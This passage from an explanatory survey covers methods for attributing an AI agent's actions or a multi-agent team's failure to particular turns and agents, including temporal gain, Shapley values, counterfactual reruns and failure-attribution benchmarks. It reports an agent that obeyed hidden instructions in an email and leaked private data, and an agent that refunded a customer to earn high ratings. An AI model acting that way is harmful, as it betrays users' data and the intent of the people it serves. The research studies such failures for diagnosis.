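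Passing on a record of each claim's source, evidence and status greatly reduced this problem, and 95.7% of claims kept their meaning to the end of the mixed chain. Part of the improvement may come from the format, because the models also had to return a structured record instead of a plain summary. *Grading the Narrators* (2026) proposes a similar system that tracks each claim's provenance and grades the agents that transmit it.

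### Temporal gain: revealing the history one step at a time

Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Why Behind the Action*, trace influence forwards. They divide an agent's history into components C₁, C₂ and so on, such as a user's message, a tool's result or a note from memory. They then reveal the components in order and record how the probability of the agent's eventual action a changes. A component's temporal gain is

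$$g_i=\log p(a\mid C_1,\ldots,C_i)-\log p(a\mid C_1,\ldots,C_{i-1})$$

One of their examples is an agent that refunds a customer who had only asked about a late parcel. Suppose the history has four components before the refund, with the following probabilities. With logarithms to base 2, a gain of 1 means that the probability doubled:

| Component revealed | Probability of a refund | Temporal gain |
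|---|---|---|
| System instructions | 0.02 | – |
| Customer's question about the parcel | 0.04 | 1 |
| Memory of high ratings after earlier refunds | 0.32 | 3 |
| Agent's thought that a refund would please the customer | 0.64 | 1 |

The memory gets the largest gain. The customer's question raises the probability by only 2 percentage points and the agent's thought raises it by 32, but they get equal gains because logarithms measure proportional changes.

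The method needs only one calculation per component and never deletes a turn from the middle of a history. Every shortened history is one that actually existed at some point, which avoids the illegal games and broken rallies that other forms of removal can create. But the scores depend on the order of the turns. Suppose two turns by different actors raise the probability of an action from 0.1 to 0.8, a total gain of 3. They may be redundant, so that either is enough, or complementary, so that neither has any effect alone:

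| | Temporal gain: earlier turn | Temporal gain: later turn | Shapley value of each | Leave-one-out score of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant turns | 3 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Complementary turns | 0 | 3 | 1.5 | 3 |

The earlier of two redundant turns takes all the credit, as does the later of two complementary ones. This happens because temporal gain uses a single order, whereas the Shapley value averages over all orders. Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, describe a family of scores that includes both:

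$$\phi_i^{(w)}=\sum_{\pi}w(\pi)\,\bigl[v(P_i^{\pi}\cup\{i\})-v(P_i^{\pi})\bigr]$$

Here P_i^π contains the inputs that come before i in the order π, and w(π) is the weight of that order. Equal weights give the ordinary Shapley value, and putting all the weight on the order of events gives temporal gain. Every choice of weights preserves efficiency, linearity and the null-player property, but unequal weights can violate symmetry.

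Frye and colleagues see this as an advantage when one input causes another. In a model that predicts income, a person's sex had a fairly small Shapley value but the largest asymmetric score when it came before features such as occupation and marital status. Sex then received credit for the information it gave about those features. Similarly, if an assistant merely repeats a date the user gave, temporal gain credits the user, even if the model later reads the date from the assistant's turn.

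Complementary inputs cause the opposite problem. In *Theoretical Evaluation of Asymmetric Shapley Values for Root-Cause Analysis*, Kelen, Petreczky and colleagues (2023) consider an outcome that is the product of two independent inputs, each with an average of zero. Knowing only one input does not improve the prediction, so whichever comes second gets all the credit. They conclude that such scores are not always reliable for finding root causes. In the airline conversation, if the promise required both the insurance record and the health reason, the customer would get the credit for the combination because the health reason came later. If the customer had given the reason before the lookup, the tool would have received that credit.

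### Drop and hold scores for sentences

Once temporal gain has identified an important component, Qian and colleagues look for the sentences responsible. The drop score measures whether a sentence is necessary, and the hold score whether it is enough by itself. Let H be the history up to and including the chosen component:

$$\mathrm{Drop}(s)=\log p(a\mid H)-\log p(a\mid H\setminus s)$$

$$\mathrm{Hold}(s)=\log p(a\mid s)-\log p(a\mid H)$$

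Adding them gives the final score. The terms for the full history cancel, leaving log p(a | s) − log p(a | H∖s), a comparison of the sentence alone with everything else. Suppose the action has a probability of 0.8 given the full history:

| Sentence | Probability without it | Probability with it alone | Drop | Hold | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contains a fact found nowhere else | 0.1 | 0.4 | 3 | −1 | 2 |
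| Repeats a fact found elsewhere | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Irrelevant | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0 | −4 | −4 |

Drop is a leave-one-out score, and it alone cannot distinguish the repeated fact from the irrelevant sentence. Hold does distinguish them, but it requires the model to score an action from only one sentence, which is very unlike a normal agent's history.

Qian and colleagues tested the approach on eight histories that Llama-3.1-70B had produced, using the same model for attribution. In four the agent behaved properly, and in four it did something questionable without an obvious error. In one of these, the agent followed hidden instructions in an email and leaked private data. The tool result containing the email scored highest. But the tool only delivered the message, so an actor-level analysis should also consider the attacker who wrote it, even though the attacker has no turn in the history.

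In two other cases, the highest-scoring turn was one in which the agent passed on something the user had said. In the first, a user reported heavy rain, and the agent noted the rain and a high risk level in its memory before moving a delivery to the garage. The memory note scored highest. In the second, a user reported a knee injury and the agent switched to gentler exercises. The agent's reply acknowledging the injury had the most influence on its later advice. Both turns added a judgement to the user's report, so crediting the agent is not necessarily wrong, but the scores don't show that the information came from the user.

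Five people also marked the sentences most likely to have influenced each action, and the researchers kept only those that all five had chosen. The combined score ranked one of these sentences first 94% of the time, compared with 81% for leave-one-out. Both percentages match multiples of one sixteenth after rounding, so the difference is probably two out of 16 components. The test also measured only how well the methods found sentences within components that temporal gain had already selected, not whether those were the right components.

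### Temporal gain against leave-one-out

A larger benchmark tests that choice. For *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (2026), Chen, Sun and colleagues collected 1,351 agent histories and labelled one component in each as the primary cause of a particular action. They compared temporal gain with leave-one-out on 1,349 of them. The table shows how often each method ranked the labelled component first:

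| Behaviour to explain | Histories | Temporal gain | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrying out the user's task | 409 | 62.1% | 37.2% |
| Unsafe action | 531 | 34.1% | 54.1% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 409 | 15.4% | 69.7% |
| All | 1,349 | 36.9% | 53.7% |

Leave-one-out did better overall, but temporal gain did much better when the agent was carrying out the user's task. This is probably because the user's request comes early and the agent's later turns repeat parts of it. Temporal gain credits the first appearance of the information, while leave-one-out gives the request little credit if the later turns can replace it.

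The effect of distance fits this explanation. For unsafe actions, leave-one-out found 85.2% of causes immediately before the action but only 36.8% of those further back. Temporal gain found 41.3% and 30.1%, respectively. Intermediate turns thus removed most of leave-one-out's advantage, though longer histories also contain more candidate causes. Neither method is reliable when other turns separate the cause from the action.

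Chen and colleagues also labelled some of the other steps leading to unsafe actions. Leave-one-out was better in all three collections at finding the steps by which an agent carried out an attack. Its three highest-ranked components included 64% to 90% of these steps on average, compared with 26% to 66% for temporal gain. Temporal gain was better in two of the three collections at finding the earlier steps through which an attacker's influence had spread, although one of these collections had only 12 examples.

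Language models helped produce these labels, and the researchers acknowledge that some histories have more than one plausible explanation. Requiring a single primary cause is especially awkward when two turns by different actors were both necessary. The benchmark also combines each tool call with its result in one component, so it cannot show whether a method distinguishes the assistant that made a request from the tool that returned the result.

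## Rerunning the interaction to measure an actor's effect

Almost every score described so far comes from editing a finished history while holding the other actors' turns fixed. A coach can't use such a score to judge whether B should have played a different shot, because A would have responded to that shot.

### When editing and rerunning disagree

Suppose B smashes and A stays back to defend, which leaves B with a 50% chance of winning the rally. The coach wonders whether B should have played a drop, a soft shot that lands just over the net. B's chance of winning depends on both players:

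| | A stays back | A runs forward |
|---|---|---|
| B smashes | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| B plays a drop | 0.8 | 0.3 |

If an analyst edits the record to replace the smash with a drop but leaves A at the back of the court, B's chance of winning rises by 0.3. If the players instead replay the rally from the drop, A sees it and runs forward, and B's chance falls by 0.2. The drop looks better in the edited record only because A's recorded response can't change.

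Some experiments let only one side respond to a change. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) changes one assistant reply in a finished chat and has the assistant answer the user's later messages again, without changing those messages. The user's next question stays in the chat even if the changed reply already answers it. The results therefore hold only for the recorded user messages.

A full rerun requires the other actors or a simulation of them. *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) uses a driving simulator in which the other vehicles replan their moves. To explain a car's behaviour, a language model sends the simulator commands such as "remove" and "whatif". In one scenario, an orange car cuts in front of a blue one and slows down to turn right, and the blue car moves to the left lane.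 When the language model removes the orange car, the blue car stays in its lane, so its lane change was a response to the orange car.

Gyevnár and colleagues tested this on ten scenarios with up to five vehicles. For all five language models, access to the simulator raised the rated correctness of the explanations, by 0.23 to 0.64 points on a five-point scale. Another language model rated each explanation by comparing it with the researchers' own. The method worked less well when a driver behaved irrationally, because the language models never proposed a rerun in which a car behaved that way.

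Reruns also differ from one another by chance. *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (2026) examines games in which language-model agents debate and vote. The experimenters rewrite one speaker's language and replay each game from saved checkpoints. Because the underlying model can give different responses to the same prompt even at temperature 0, the setting meant to minimise randomness, they also replay each checkpoint without rewriting and compare the two replays. Otherwise, a chance difference could look like the speaker's effect.

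### Separating the agents' responses from the situation

A rerun shows that a different action would have changed the outcome, but not how. *Agent-Specific Effects* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an AI that recommends treatments for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, and a clinician who can override it. Suppose the patient would have survived if the AI had recommended a different treatment. That treatment may have been better, or it may have been so unsuitable that the clinician would have overridden it with a good one. The total effect of the AI's recommendation is the same in both cases.

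Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, divide such an effect into two parts. They start from a recorded run τ with outcome Y(τ) and replace one action with an alternative, a. The total counterfactual effect is the change in the outcome when everything afterwards responds to a:

$$\mathrm{TCFE}=E[Y_a\mid\tau]-Y(\tau)$$

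We want to know what would have happened to this patient, rather than to patients in general. We therefore condition on τ, so that the rerun keeps what the record shows about luck.

They then define a mixed case, with outcome Y_I. The original action keeps its direct effect on the situation, but from then on all agents act as they would have acted after a. In the rally, this is the cell where B smashes and A runs forward as if to reach a drop. Two further quantities use this case:

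$$\text{tot-ASE}=E[Y_I\mid\tau]-Y(\tau),\qquad \text{r-SSE}=E[Y_I\mid\tau]-E[Y_a\mid\tau]$$

The total agent-specific effect, tot-ASE, is the part of the change that passes through the agents' later actions. The reverse state-specific effect, r-SSE, is the change from putting the original action's direct effect back after the agents have adjusted to a. When we subtract one from the other, the mixed case cancels out, which proves their theorem:

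$$\mathrm{TCFE}=\text{tot-ASE}-\text{r-SSE}$$

In the rally, tot-ASE is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 and r-SSE is 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6. The total effect of the drop is tot-ASE minus r-SSE, which is 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, the same as in the rerun.

We can't add tot-ASE to the result of editing, which Triantafyllou and colleagues call the state-specific effect, because running forward helps A against a drop and hurts A against a smash. Adding them would give the wrong total, 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7.

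The theorem always gives the right total, but how the total is divided depends on which change comes first. The formula changes A's response first, which adds 0.4, and then the shot, which subtracts 0.6. If we change the shot first, it adds 0.3, and A's response then subtracts 0.5. Both orders give −0.2, but A's response appears to help B in the first order and hurt B in the second. A coach who saw only the +0.4 could conclude that A's reaction to the drop would help B, when that reaction is why the drop fails.

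### Dividing the agents' part among them

To split tot-ASE among the agents, Triantafyllou and colleagues define v(S) as the change in the outcome when the agents in group S act as they would have after action a and all other agents repeat their recorded actions. Each agent's share is its Shapley value under v.

The new actions for the agents in S come from a complete rerun in which everyone responds to everyone else. This matters in the 2023 paper's example of a clinician who ignores the AI's recommendations but takes over whenever the patient's condition becomes critical. A different early treatment can change when the clinician takes over, and therefore the clinician's later decisions. With an older measure, the path-specific effect, the clinician can see the new recommendation while the patient still gets the original treatment. That effect would always be zero here because this clinician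 ignores recommendations.

However, most of these groups correspond to events that could hardly occur. The clinician may respond to a condition that the patient doesn't have, just as A ran forward for a drop that B didn't play. Only the total effect describes something that an actual rerun could produce.

### The sepsis case

The main example is a simulated patient whose treatment failed. At step 10, the clinician followed the AI's recommendation of mechanical ventilation. Triantafyllou and colleagues estimate that if the clinician had overridden the AI and given vasopressors, which raise blood pressure, the treatment would have had an 82% chance of succeeding. Since the recorded treatment failed, the total effect is 0.82. About 0.374 of this effect (45.6%) passes through the later actions of the AI and the clinician, and 0.446 (54.4%) through the patient's state.

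The 0.374 has a concrete meaning. If the patient had still received ventilation at step 10, but the AI and the clinician had then made the choices they would have made after vasopressors, the treatment would have succeeded with a probability of about 37%. More of this part belongs to the AI than to the clinician. The researchers suggest that a clinician who couldn't foresee the AI's responses might bear 73.5% of the blame, which implies the following split:

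| Route from the override to the outcome | Effect | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's later recommendations | 0.217 | 26.5% |
| The clinician's own later actions | 0.157 | 19.1% |
| The patient's state | 0.446 | 54.4% |
| Total | 0.820 | 100% |

They also divide the last part among the patient's states at different steps, according to how much knowing each state reduces the uncertainty about that part's size. Nearly all of it goes to the state at step 13, but the override may have affected the patient more at another step. A state that changes a lot but entirely predictably gets no share, because knowing it removes no uncertainty.

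### What the record cannot determine

The 82% estimates how one patient would have responded to a treatment they never received. No amount of data alone can supply such a figure. Suppose treatment P works for 50% of patients and treatment Q for 70%. If a patient fails to recover on P, those rates don't determine how likely it is that Q would have worked for that patient.

Q works for 70 of 100 patients. P works for only 50, so at least 20 of those 70 must be among the 50 for whom P fails. Q therefore works for at least 20/50, or 40%, of the patients for whom P fails, and it might work for all of them. No patient receives both treatments under identical conditions, so the records are consistent with any figure from 40% to 100%.

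Triantafyllou and colleagues make two assumptions that together yield a single answer. Under noise monotonicity, luck lies on a scale, and more luck never leads to a lower-ranked result, whatever the circumstances. P then works for the luckiest 50 patients and Q for the luckiest 70. Of the 50 patients for whom P fails, Q works for the luckiest 20, so the answer is 40%. Noise monotonicity is compatible with any set of observed frequencies, so ordinary data could not refute it.

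When there are more than two possible results, someone has to rank them, but treatments and patient states have no obvious ranking. The researchers repeated the sepsis experiments with five other randomly chosen rankings and drew similar conclusions.

The other assumption is that the sources of luck are independent. It fails if a clinician notices a warning sign that isn't in the data, because the sign affects both the clinician's choice of treatment and the patient's chances. They acknowledge that such assumptions often fail in practice, and in those cases suggest reporting a range, like the 40% to 100% above.

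### Tests in a gridworld and on simulated patients

The first experiment used a small grid on which two software actors collect coloured objects and deliver them for a reward. A language model, the Planner, tells them what to do. Some cells have random penalties, which are lower for an actor carrying an object of the matching colour. In the recorded run, the Planner told both actors to pick up pink objects. The researchers then forced the second actor to pick up a green one instead, and the Planner responded by sending that actor to the green destination. In one sampled rerun, total reward rose from 183.2 to 199.0.

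The estimated effects matched the theorem, but tot-ASE and the state-specific effect did not add up to the total. The second actor received all of tot-ASE. The first actor scored zero because it behaved the same way as before. The Planner had changed its instructions but also scored zero, because it can't act on the grid directly.

The Planner scores zero because the second actor's new route already includes its response to the new instruction, so adding the Planner to a group changes nothing. The method will always give a zero to an agent that influences the outcome only by telling others what to do, however much they depend on it. This limit would be a serious drawback in a team of language models, where most actions are messages. The method does measure such influence when the Planner's instruction is the action under study. Making the Planner ask for the green object had the same total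 effect as before, and all of it passed through the second actor's response.

The second experiment used 600 simulated sepsis treatments that had failed. In each round, the AI recommended one of eight treatments, and the clinician could override it. A treatment succeeded if the patient survived 20 rounds or left hospital earlier. The researchers tried all alternative actions and kept the 8,728 with a total effect of at least 0.8. The separate effects through the clinician and the AI did not add up to tot-ASE, with discrepancies of up to 95%, whereas the Shapley scores always added up to it.

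They also varied how far the clinician trusted the AI. As trust rose, the clinician's share fell, and it reached zero when the clinician never overrode a recommendation. A sensible measure should give this result, since such a clinician has no influence on the treatment. The result is only weak evidence about real clinicians, because the simulation determined how this one behaved.

### Four interventions on a team of agents

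Reruns are easier to arrange when every actor is software. Lu and colleagues reran entire teams of language-model agents on many tasks, so their scores describe an agent's average effect on the team rather than its part in any one transcript. To value a group of agents, they intervened on every agent in it and measured the team's average success rate. An agent's score is the resulting change in success, so removing an agent that the team needs gives that agent a negative score.

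They compared four interventions:

| Intervention | What happens to the agent | What the score reflects |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation | The researchers remove it and rerun the task | How much the team needs someone in that role |
| Imagined removal | A language model judges how the team would do without it | The judge's prediction |
| Model replacement | It runs on GPT-OSS-120B instead of GPT-5.4 | How much the role depends on the stronger model |
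| Prompt optimisation | It gets an automatically improved prompt | How much better instructions would help |

The tasks came from four benchmarks: PlanCraft (crafting items in a game like Minecraft), WorkBench (office work), BrowseComp-Plus (research in a fixed collection of documents) and LiveCodeBench (programming). The researchers used 100 tasks from each to compute the scores and another 200 to test the effect of acting on those scores.

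Each team had one of four structures. In the independent structure, four or five agents worked alone and the system returned the first successful attempt. In the decentralised structure, the agents shared their findings after each round. The centralised structure added an orchestrator that assigned the work and wrote the final answer, and the hybrid structure also let the other agents talk to one another.

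### Imagined removals

Rerunning PlanCraft with every possible team cost an average of $264 for each structure, while asking a judge about the same teams cost $6.70. But the judges' predictions differed from the rerun results in 30% to 52% of individual PlanCraft cases. Most of the errors were predictions that a reduced team would succeed when it failed.

GPT-5.4 was no better at this than the smaller GPT-5-mini, and it overestimated success more. Asking the judge to follow a detailed rubric, revise its answer or vote over several attempts did not consistently help. With the rubric or revision, judges overestimated the average success rate of centralised and hybrid teams by 0.43 to 0.47, when the true averages were 0.11 to 0.15.

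Judges were sometimes better at ranking teams than at predicting their success rates. For centralised PlanCraft teams, the judges' rankings had a correlation of 0.67 to 0.80 with those from real removals. Two separate sets of real removals had a correlation of only 0.76 to 0.86, so the best judge matched the real rankings about as closely as a second set of removals would. But for hybrid teams, the judges' correlation was between −0.08 and 0.14. On BrowseComp-Plus, with independent agents, it was about −0.75, meaning the judges ranked the teams largely in reverse.

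The judges did best where the answer was easy to work out. In LiveCodeBench, only one agent, the Coder, can write the solution, so a team without it must fail. When the agents worked independently, the judges mostly predicted this failure. When the agents could communicate, the judges often predicted that teams without a Coder would succeed.

### How the intervention changes the scores

Lu and colleagues measured how far the scores were concentrated on a few agents. If p_i is agent i's share of the total absolute score, the normalised entropy for n agents is

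$$H=-\frac{1}{\log n}\sum_i p_i\log p_i$$

It is 1 when all agents have equal scores and 0 when one agent has the entire score. The results for PlanCraft were:

| Intervention | Independent | Decentralised | Centralised | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation | 0.724 | 0.713 | 0.580 | 0.599 |
| Imagined removal | 0.860 | 0.808 | 0.422 | 0.424 |
| Model replacement | 0.711 | 0.469 | 0.929 | 0.817 |
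| Prompt optimisation | 0.796 | 0.657 | 0.811 | 0.728 |

In the two structures with an orchestrator, removing actors concentrates the scores more than the other interventions do. Across the four benchmarks, removing the orchestrator lowered the success rate by 0.16 to 0.34, measured by Shapley value. Giving it a weaker model changed the rate by no more than 0.04, so the teams needed an orchestrator but not necessarily a strong one.

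An even spread can also be a sign that the effects are small. The median absolute effect of replacing a model was only 0.012, while a success rate based on 100 tasks and three runs can have a standard error of nearly 0.03. Shapley values average over many comparisons of such rates, which reduces the noise, but noise may still explain some of the apparent evenness.

The meaning of an agent's score depends heavily on the intervention used to measure it. In the structures without an orchestrator, for example, removing the Coder lowered performance by 0.62 to 0.64, more than removing any other agent, while improving its prompt raised performance by only 0.02 to 0.03. The large drop is also partly due to the researchers' decision to let no other agent write code.

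Someone who wants to improve a team should therefore measure the effect of the change they intend to make. Lu and colleagues tested this by choosing one agent in each team to receive a better prompt. The teams averaged 44.2% success when they chose the agent by removal scores, compared with 49.1% (Shapley values) and 48.0% (leave-one-out) when they used prompt-optimisation scores.

### The cost and accuracy of leave-one-out

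Lu and colleagues found that leave-one-out used 2.2 to 11.9 times fewer tokens than computing exact Shapley values. The two methods' rankings had an average correlation of 0.66 to 0.82, depending on the intervention.

Some of this agreement comes from agents the team can't succeed without. If a team without the Coder always fails, the other agents can contribute only when the Coder is present, as it is when leave-one-out removes one of them. Recomputing the Shapley values with the essential agent always in place lowered the correlation among the remaining agents by 0.113 on average.

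Leave-one-out did much worse on WorkBench, where its correlation with Shapley values was 0.10 to 0.50, because two agents with the same role and tools could substitute for each other. But the choice of method made little difference when the researchers intervened on agents in order of their scores. Leave-one-out was worse by 0.004 on average on a summary measure of success with a typical value of 0.38.

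### A medical team with two objectives

The scores also depend on what counts as success. Lu and colleagues studied MDTeamGPT, a simulated medical team in which one agent assigns the case, specialists discuss it and reviewers check the result. They replaced each agent's model, GPT-5-mini, with Qwen 3.5 (27B) and measured the change in diagnostic accuracy on 100 exam questions and in ethical reasoning on 200 others.

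The agents' ranking by accuracy was nearly the reverse of their ranking by ethics. Replacing the specialists' model slightly lowered accuracy but raised the ethics score by 0.06. Replacing the safety reviewer's model lowered accuracy by 0.01 and the ethics score by 0.08. The researchers then replaced the models of three agents that seemed to be lowering the ethics score. This raised the score by 4 percentage points with no loss of accuracy, whereas removing three agents lowered it by 4.6 points. The samples are small, so an accuracy change of 0.01 is a single question and a gain of 4 points is about eight answers.

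### Scoring agents from a single transcript

Other researchers try to avoid reruns. *Knowledge-Based Zero-Replay Debugging of Multi-Agent LLM Traces* (2026) describes rewinding, editing and rerunning as the standard way to measure an event's effect, and presents a system that predicts which events would have the largest effects. In *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Jiang, Zhu and Zhu (2026) examine which agents' statements support the final answer in the existing transcript, without trying to predict the result of a rerun.

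Their method starts with the points in the answer that earn marks under a scoring rubric. A language model traces each point back through the statements it repeats or builds on, and records which agent made each statement. The method then finds the smallest groups of agents whose statements are enough to support the point. It computes Shapley values by assuming that a group earns the marks only if it contains one of these smallest groups.

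In one of their examples, agent B supplies the key evidence, C rewrites it, and E writes the answer from B's original. Agents A and D add background and a summary that the answer doesn't use. The trace may yield two supporting groups, {B, E} and {B, C, E}. The second group contains the first, so C isn't needed and the method discards the second group. B and E each get half the credit, and A, C and D get none.

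Jiang and colleagues compared their scores with exact Shapley values from reruns on 50 medical questions, each answered by a team of three agents:

| Method | Rank correlation with exact Shapley values | Model calls per question |
|---|---|---|
| Exact Shapley values | 1.000 | 95.9 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.575 | 54.8 |
| A judge that scores the whole transcript | 0.479 | 13.7 |
| Semantic cooperative game | 0.814 | 13.7 |

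The method came closer to the exact values than leave-one-out did, with a quarter as many calls, and used 85.7% fewer calls than the exact calculation. But the three agents worked on separate parts of each question without seeing one another's work, so removing one could not change what the others wrote. Rerunning differs from editing because it captures such changes, so this test leaves out that difference.

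A second experiment used four workflows in which agents built on one another's work. The researchers inserted false statements into one agent's output at a time and recorded how far the team's score fell. The size of the fall had an average rank correlation of 0.868 with the agents' semantic scores when the errors were moderate or severe, and 0.612 when they were mild. When the researchers removed agents instead, the correlation was 0.810. The main exceptions were agents that contributed little content but could still make the whole system fail when corrupted.

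The method depends on the language model's reading of the transcript, which Jiang and colleagues checked by rerunning single steps. They removed the statements that the model had identified as support for a later one, then had the agent that made the later statement write its turn again. This confirmed 149 of 160 links. The later statement appeared 95.8% of the time with the original text and 2.1% of the time with the supporting statements removed. When they reworded the text without removing anything, it appeared 96.0% of the time, so the editing itself did not cause the drop. The check shows that most of the links the model found are real, but it does not measure how many the model missed.

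Different language models also drew very different links from the same transcripts, with as little as 5.6% overlap, perhaps because some divided the text into smaller statements than others. But the resulting rankings of agents were similar, with correlations of 0.82 to 0.96.

Methods that attribute influence from a transcript are limited because the transcript contains only what the agents wrote. Suppose a reviewer warns a colleague about a dangerous drug combination, and the colleague leaves the combination out of the answer. The reviewer may score zero because no statement in the answer derives from the warning. But if the team ran again without the reviewer, the answer could include the combination.

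## Naming the agent at fault in a failed run

When a team of software agents gives a wrong answer, its developer needs to know which agent to fix. Failure attribution is the task of reading the transcript of a failed run and naming the responsible agent and the step where it went wrong. A language model, called the judge, usually does this.

A contribution score can't show which agent is at fault, because an agent can contribute heavily without making a mistake. A checker that approves a wrong answer with a single word adds nothing to the answer's content, but it may still be at fault because its job was to catch the error.

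### Two definitions of the decisive step

Suppose a user asks a team of agents to book a hotel room for at most $150 a night:

| Step | Agent | What happens | Would correcting this step save the run? | Can the run still succeed afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Coordinator | Passes on the full request | No mistake to correct | Yes |
| 2 | Planner | Leaves the price limit out of the plan | Yes | Yes |
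| 3–6 | Search agent | Follows the plan and picks a $210 room | No mistake to correct | Yes |
| 7 | Checker | Approves the room, which the system books without a right to cancel | Yes | No |

Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, look for the earliest step whose correction would have saved the run. Let Z(τ) be 1 if a run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds, and let τ̃⁽ⁱ⁾ be the run that follows when someone corrects step i and lets everything afterwards unfold from there. The decisive step is

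$$i^*=\min\{\,i : Z(\tilde\tau^{(i)})=0\,\}$$

and the agent that acted at this step is responsible. Steps 2 and 7 both meet the condition, and step 2 is earlier, so the planner is at fault.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, look for the earliest step after which failure was certain. Let τ≤t be the run up to step t, and C(τ≤t) the set of feasible ways to continue it. In the same notation, the decisive step is

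$$t^*=\min\{\,t : Z(\tau_{\le t}\oplus c)=1\ \text{ for all } c\in C(\tau_{\le t})\,\}$$

where ⊕ joins the two parts of the run. Until step 7 the checker could still reject the room, so the checker is at fault.

The definitions also differ when a run contains two fatal errors. Suppose one agent deletes the only copy of a necessary file at step 3, and another sends a client the wrong figures at step 5. Correcting either error alone would not save the run, so no step meets Liao and colleagues' condition. (Leave-one-out has the same weakness when either of two inputs is enough on its own.) Under Chen and colleagues' definition, step 3 is the decisive step.

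Both definitions depend on judgements that the formulas leave out. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the search agent might have remembered the price limit by luck. If that counts as a feasible continuation, failure is rarely certain before the last step. Chen and colleagues therefore treat an error as repairable if a later agent is explicitly responsible for catching it. If the team had no checker, the planner would be at fault under both definitions.

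The difficulty for Liao and colleagues is deciding what counts as a correction. The coordinator could have saved the run at step 1 by telling everyone to double-check the price, but not doing so wasn't a mistake. *ReCast* (2026) gives nearly the same definition and considers only the actions of language models, so it can never assign fault to a tool that returns false data.

Some failed runs have no step that makes success impossible. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, studied customer-service agents for an airline and a shop, whose success depends on the final state of a database. They replayed 596 failed runs by a Llama model and checked after each step whether the correct actions could still produce the right database. Only 66 runs (11.1%) had a step after which they could not. In most of the others, the agent gave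 up while it could still have succeeded. The share of failures with a verifiable decisive step ranged from 0% to 87.4% across agents and benchmarks.

### Disagreement among human experts

Benchmarks usually assume that each failure has one correct label. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Kim et al., 2026) argues that a failure often has more than one reasonable label, because analysts have different ideas of what the team should have done. In one example, an analyst who expects the agents to search the web first blames the step that starts with code, while another who accepts code as a starting point blames a different step.

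Three experts each marked every step they thought helped cause the failure in each of 289 runs. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, all three agreed on 16.2%, two agreed on 27.8%, and only one marked 56.1%.

This is good evidence that a full list of errors depends on who writes it, but weaker evidence that experts disagree about the main error, since they could all mark the same serious mistake and differ only on minor ones. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) asked three annotators to choose only the earliest mistake responsible for the failure. At least two of them agreed on 98.2% of customer-service runs and 91.9% of much longer programming runs, although agreement between two of three is easier to reach than unanimity.

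Chen and colleagues measured agreement among their expert annotators with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. Before any discussion, alpha was 0.72 for the responsible agent and 0.64 for the step, so the experts agreed fairly well.

As an alternative, In and colleagues propose ranking the steps by how many experts marked them and comparing this ranking with the judge's. A perfect ranking scores 1, and the top places count most. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 on runs by a hand-designed team, where random rankings scored 0.13, and 0.79 on shorter runs by automatically assembled teams, where random rankings scored 0.31. Asking three different models once each worked better than asking any one model three times.

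The paper concludes that earlier benchmarks made language models look worse at this task than they are. But its scoring gives a judge partial credit for a step that only one expert marked, so the scores aren't comparable with the accuracy of naming a single step. The results show that models can find steps that experts consider suspicious, which is useful to a developer with time to check several.

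### Why agent accuracy is the easier score

Most studies report agent accuracy, the share of runs in which the judge names the right agent, and step accuracy, the share in which it names the exact step. In both formal definitions, the responsible agent is the one that acted at the decisive step, and *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) likewise predicts the agent from the step it picks. A judge that finds the right step therefore always gets the right agent, but a judge can also pick the wrong step and still name the right agent.

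Suppose one agent takes 60 of the 100 steps in every run, a second takes 30 and a third takes 10, and an error is equally likely at each step. Always naming the busiest agent is right 60% of the time. A judge that picks a step at random finds the right one only 1% of the time, but names the right agent with a probability of

$$0.6^2+0.3^2+0.1^2=0.46$$

If a judge finds the step at fault in only 10% of runs and guesses the agent at random in the rest, its agent accuracy still looks respectable, at 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.46, or about 51%.

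Real failures are also spread unevenly across agents. Chen and colleagues found that about half came from agents that interact with the outside world, such as by browsing the web or editing files. A judge could do fairly well by usually blaming such an agent.

### Results on Who&When

The standard benchmark is Who&When, published in 2025. It has 184 failed runs in which experts labelled the earliest decisive error. In 126 of them, which average about 9 steps, a system called CaptainAgent assembled the team automatically. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a hand-designed team, and average about 29 steps. Chen and colleagues cite early accuracies of 51% to 54% for identifying the agent at fault and 12.5% to 13.5% for identifying the step, close to the proportions in the example above.

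Later results are much better. The first four rows below come from Liao and colleagues. The last two come from Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, who prompted newer models directly. All figures are percentages:

| Method | Short runs: agent | Short runs: step | Long runs: agent | Long runs: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
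| Random choice | 29.1 | 19.1 | 12.0 | 4.2 |
| Whole transcript in one prompt | 59.5 | 15.9 | 48.3 | 5.2 |
| AgenTracer, a specially trained model | 63.7 | 37.3 | 63.8 | 20.7 |
| EMFA, the method of Liao and colleagues, with GPT-4o | 66.7 | 50.0 | 74.1 | 32.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65.1 | 52.4 | 67.9 | 35.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.7 | 50.8 | 82.1 | 35.7 |

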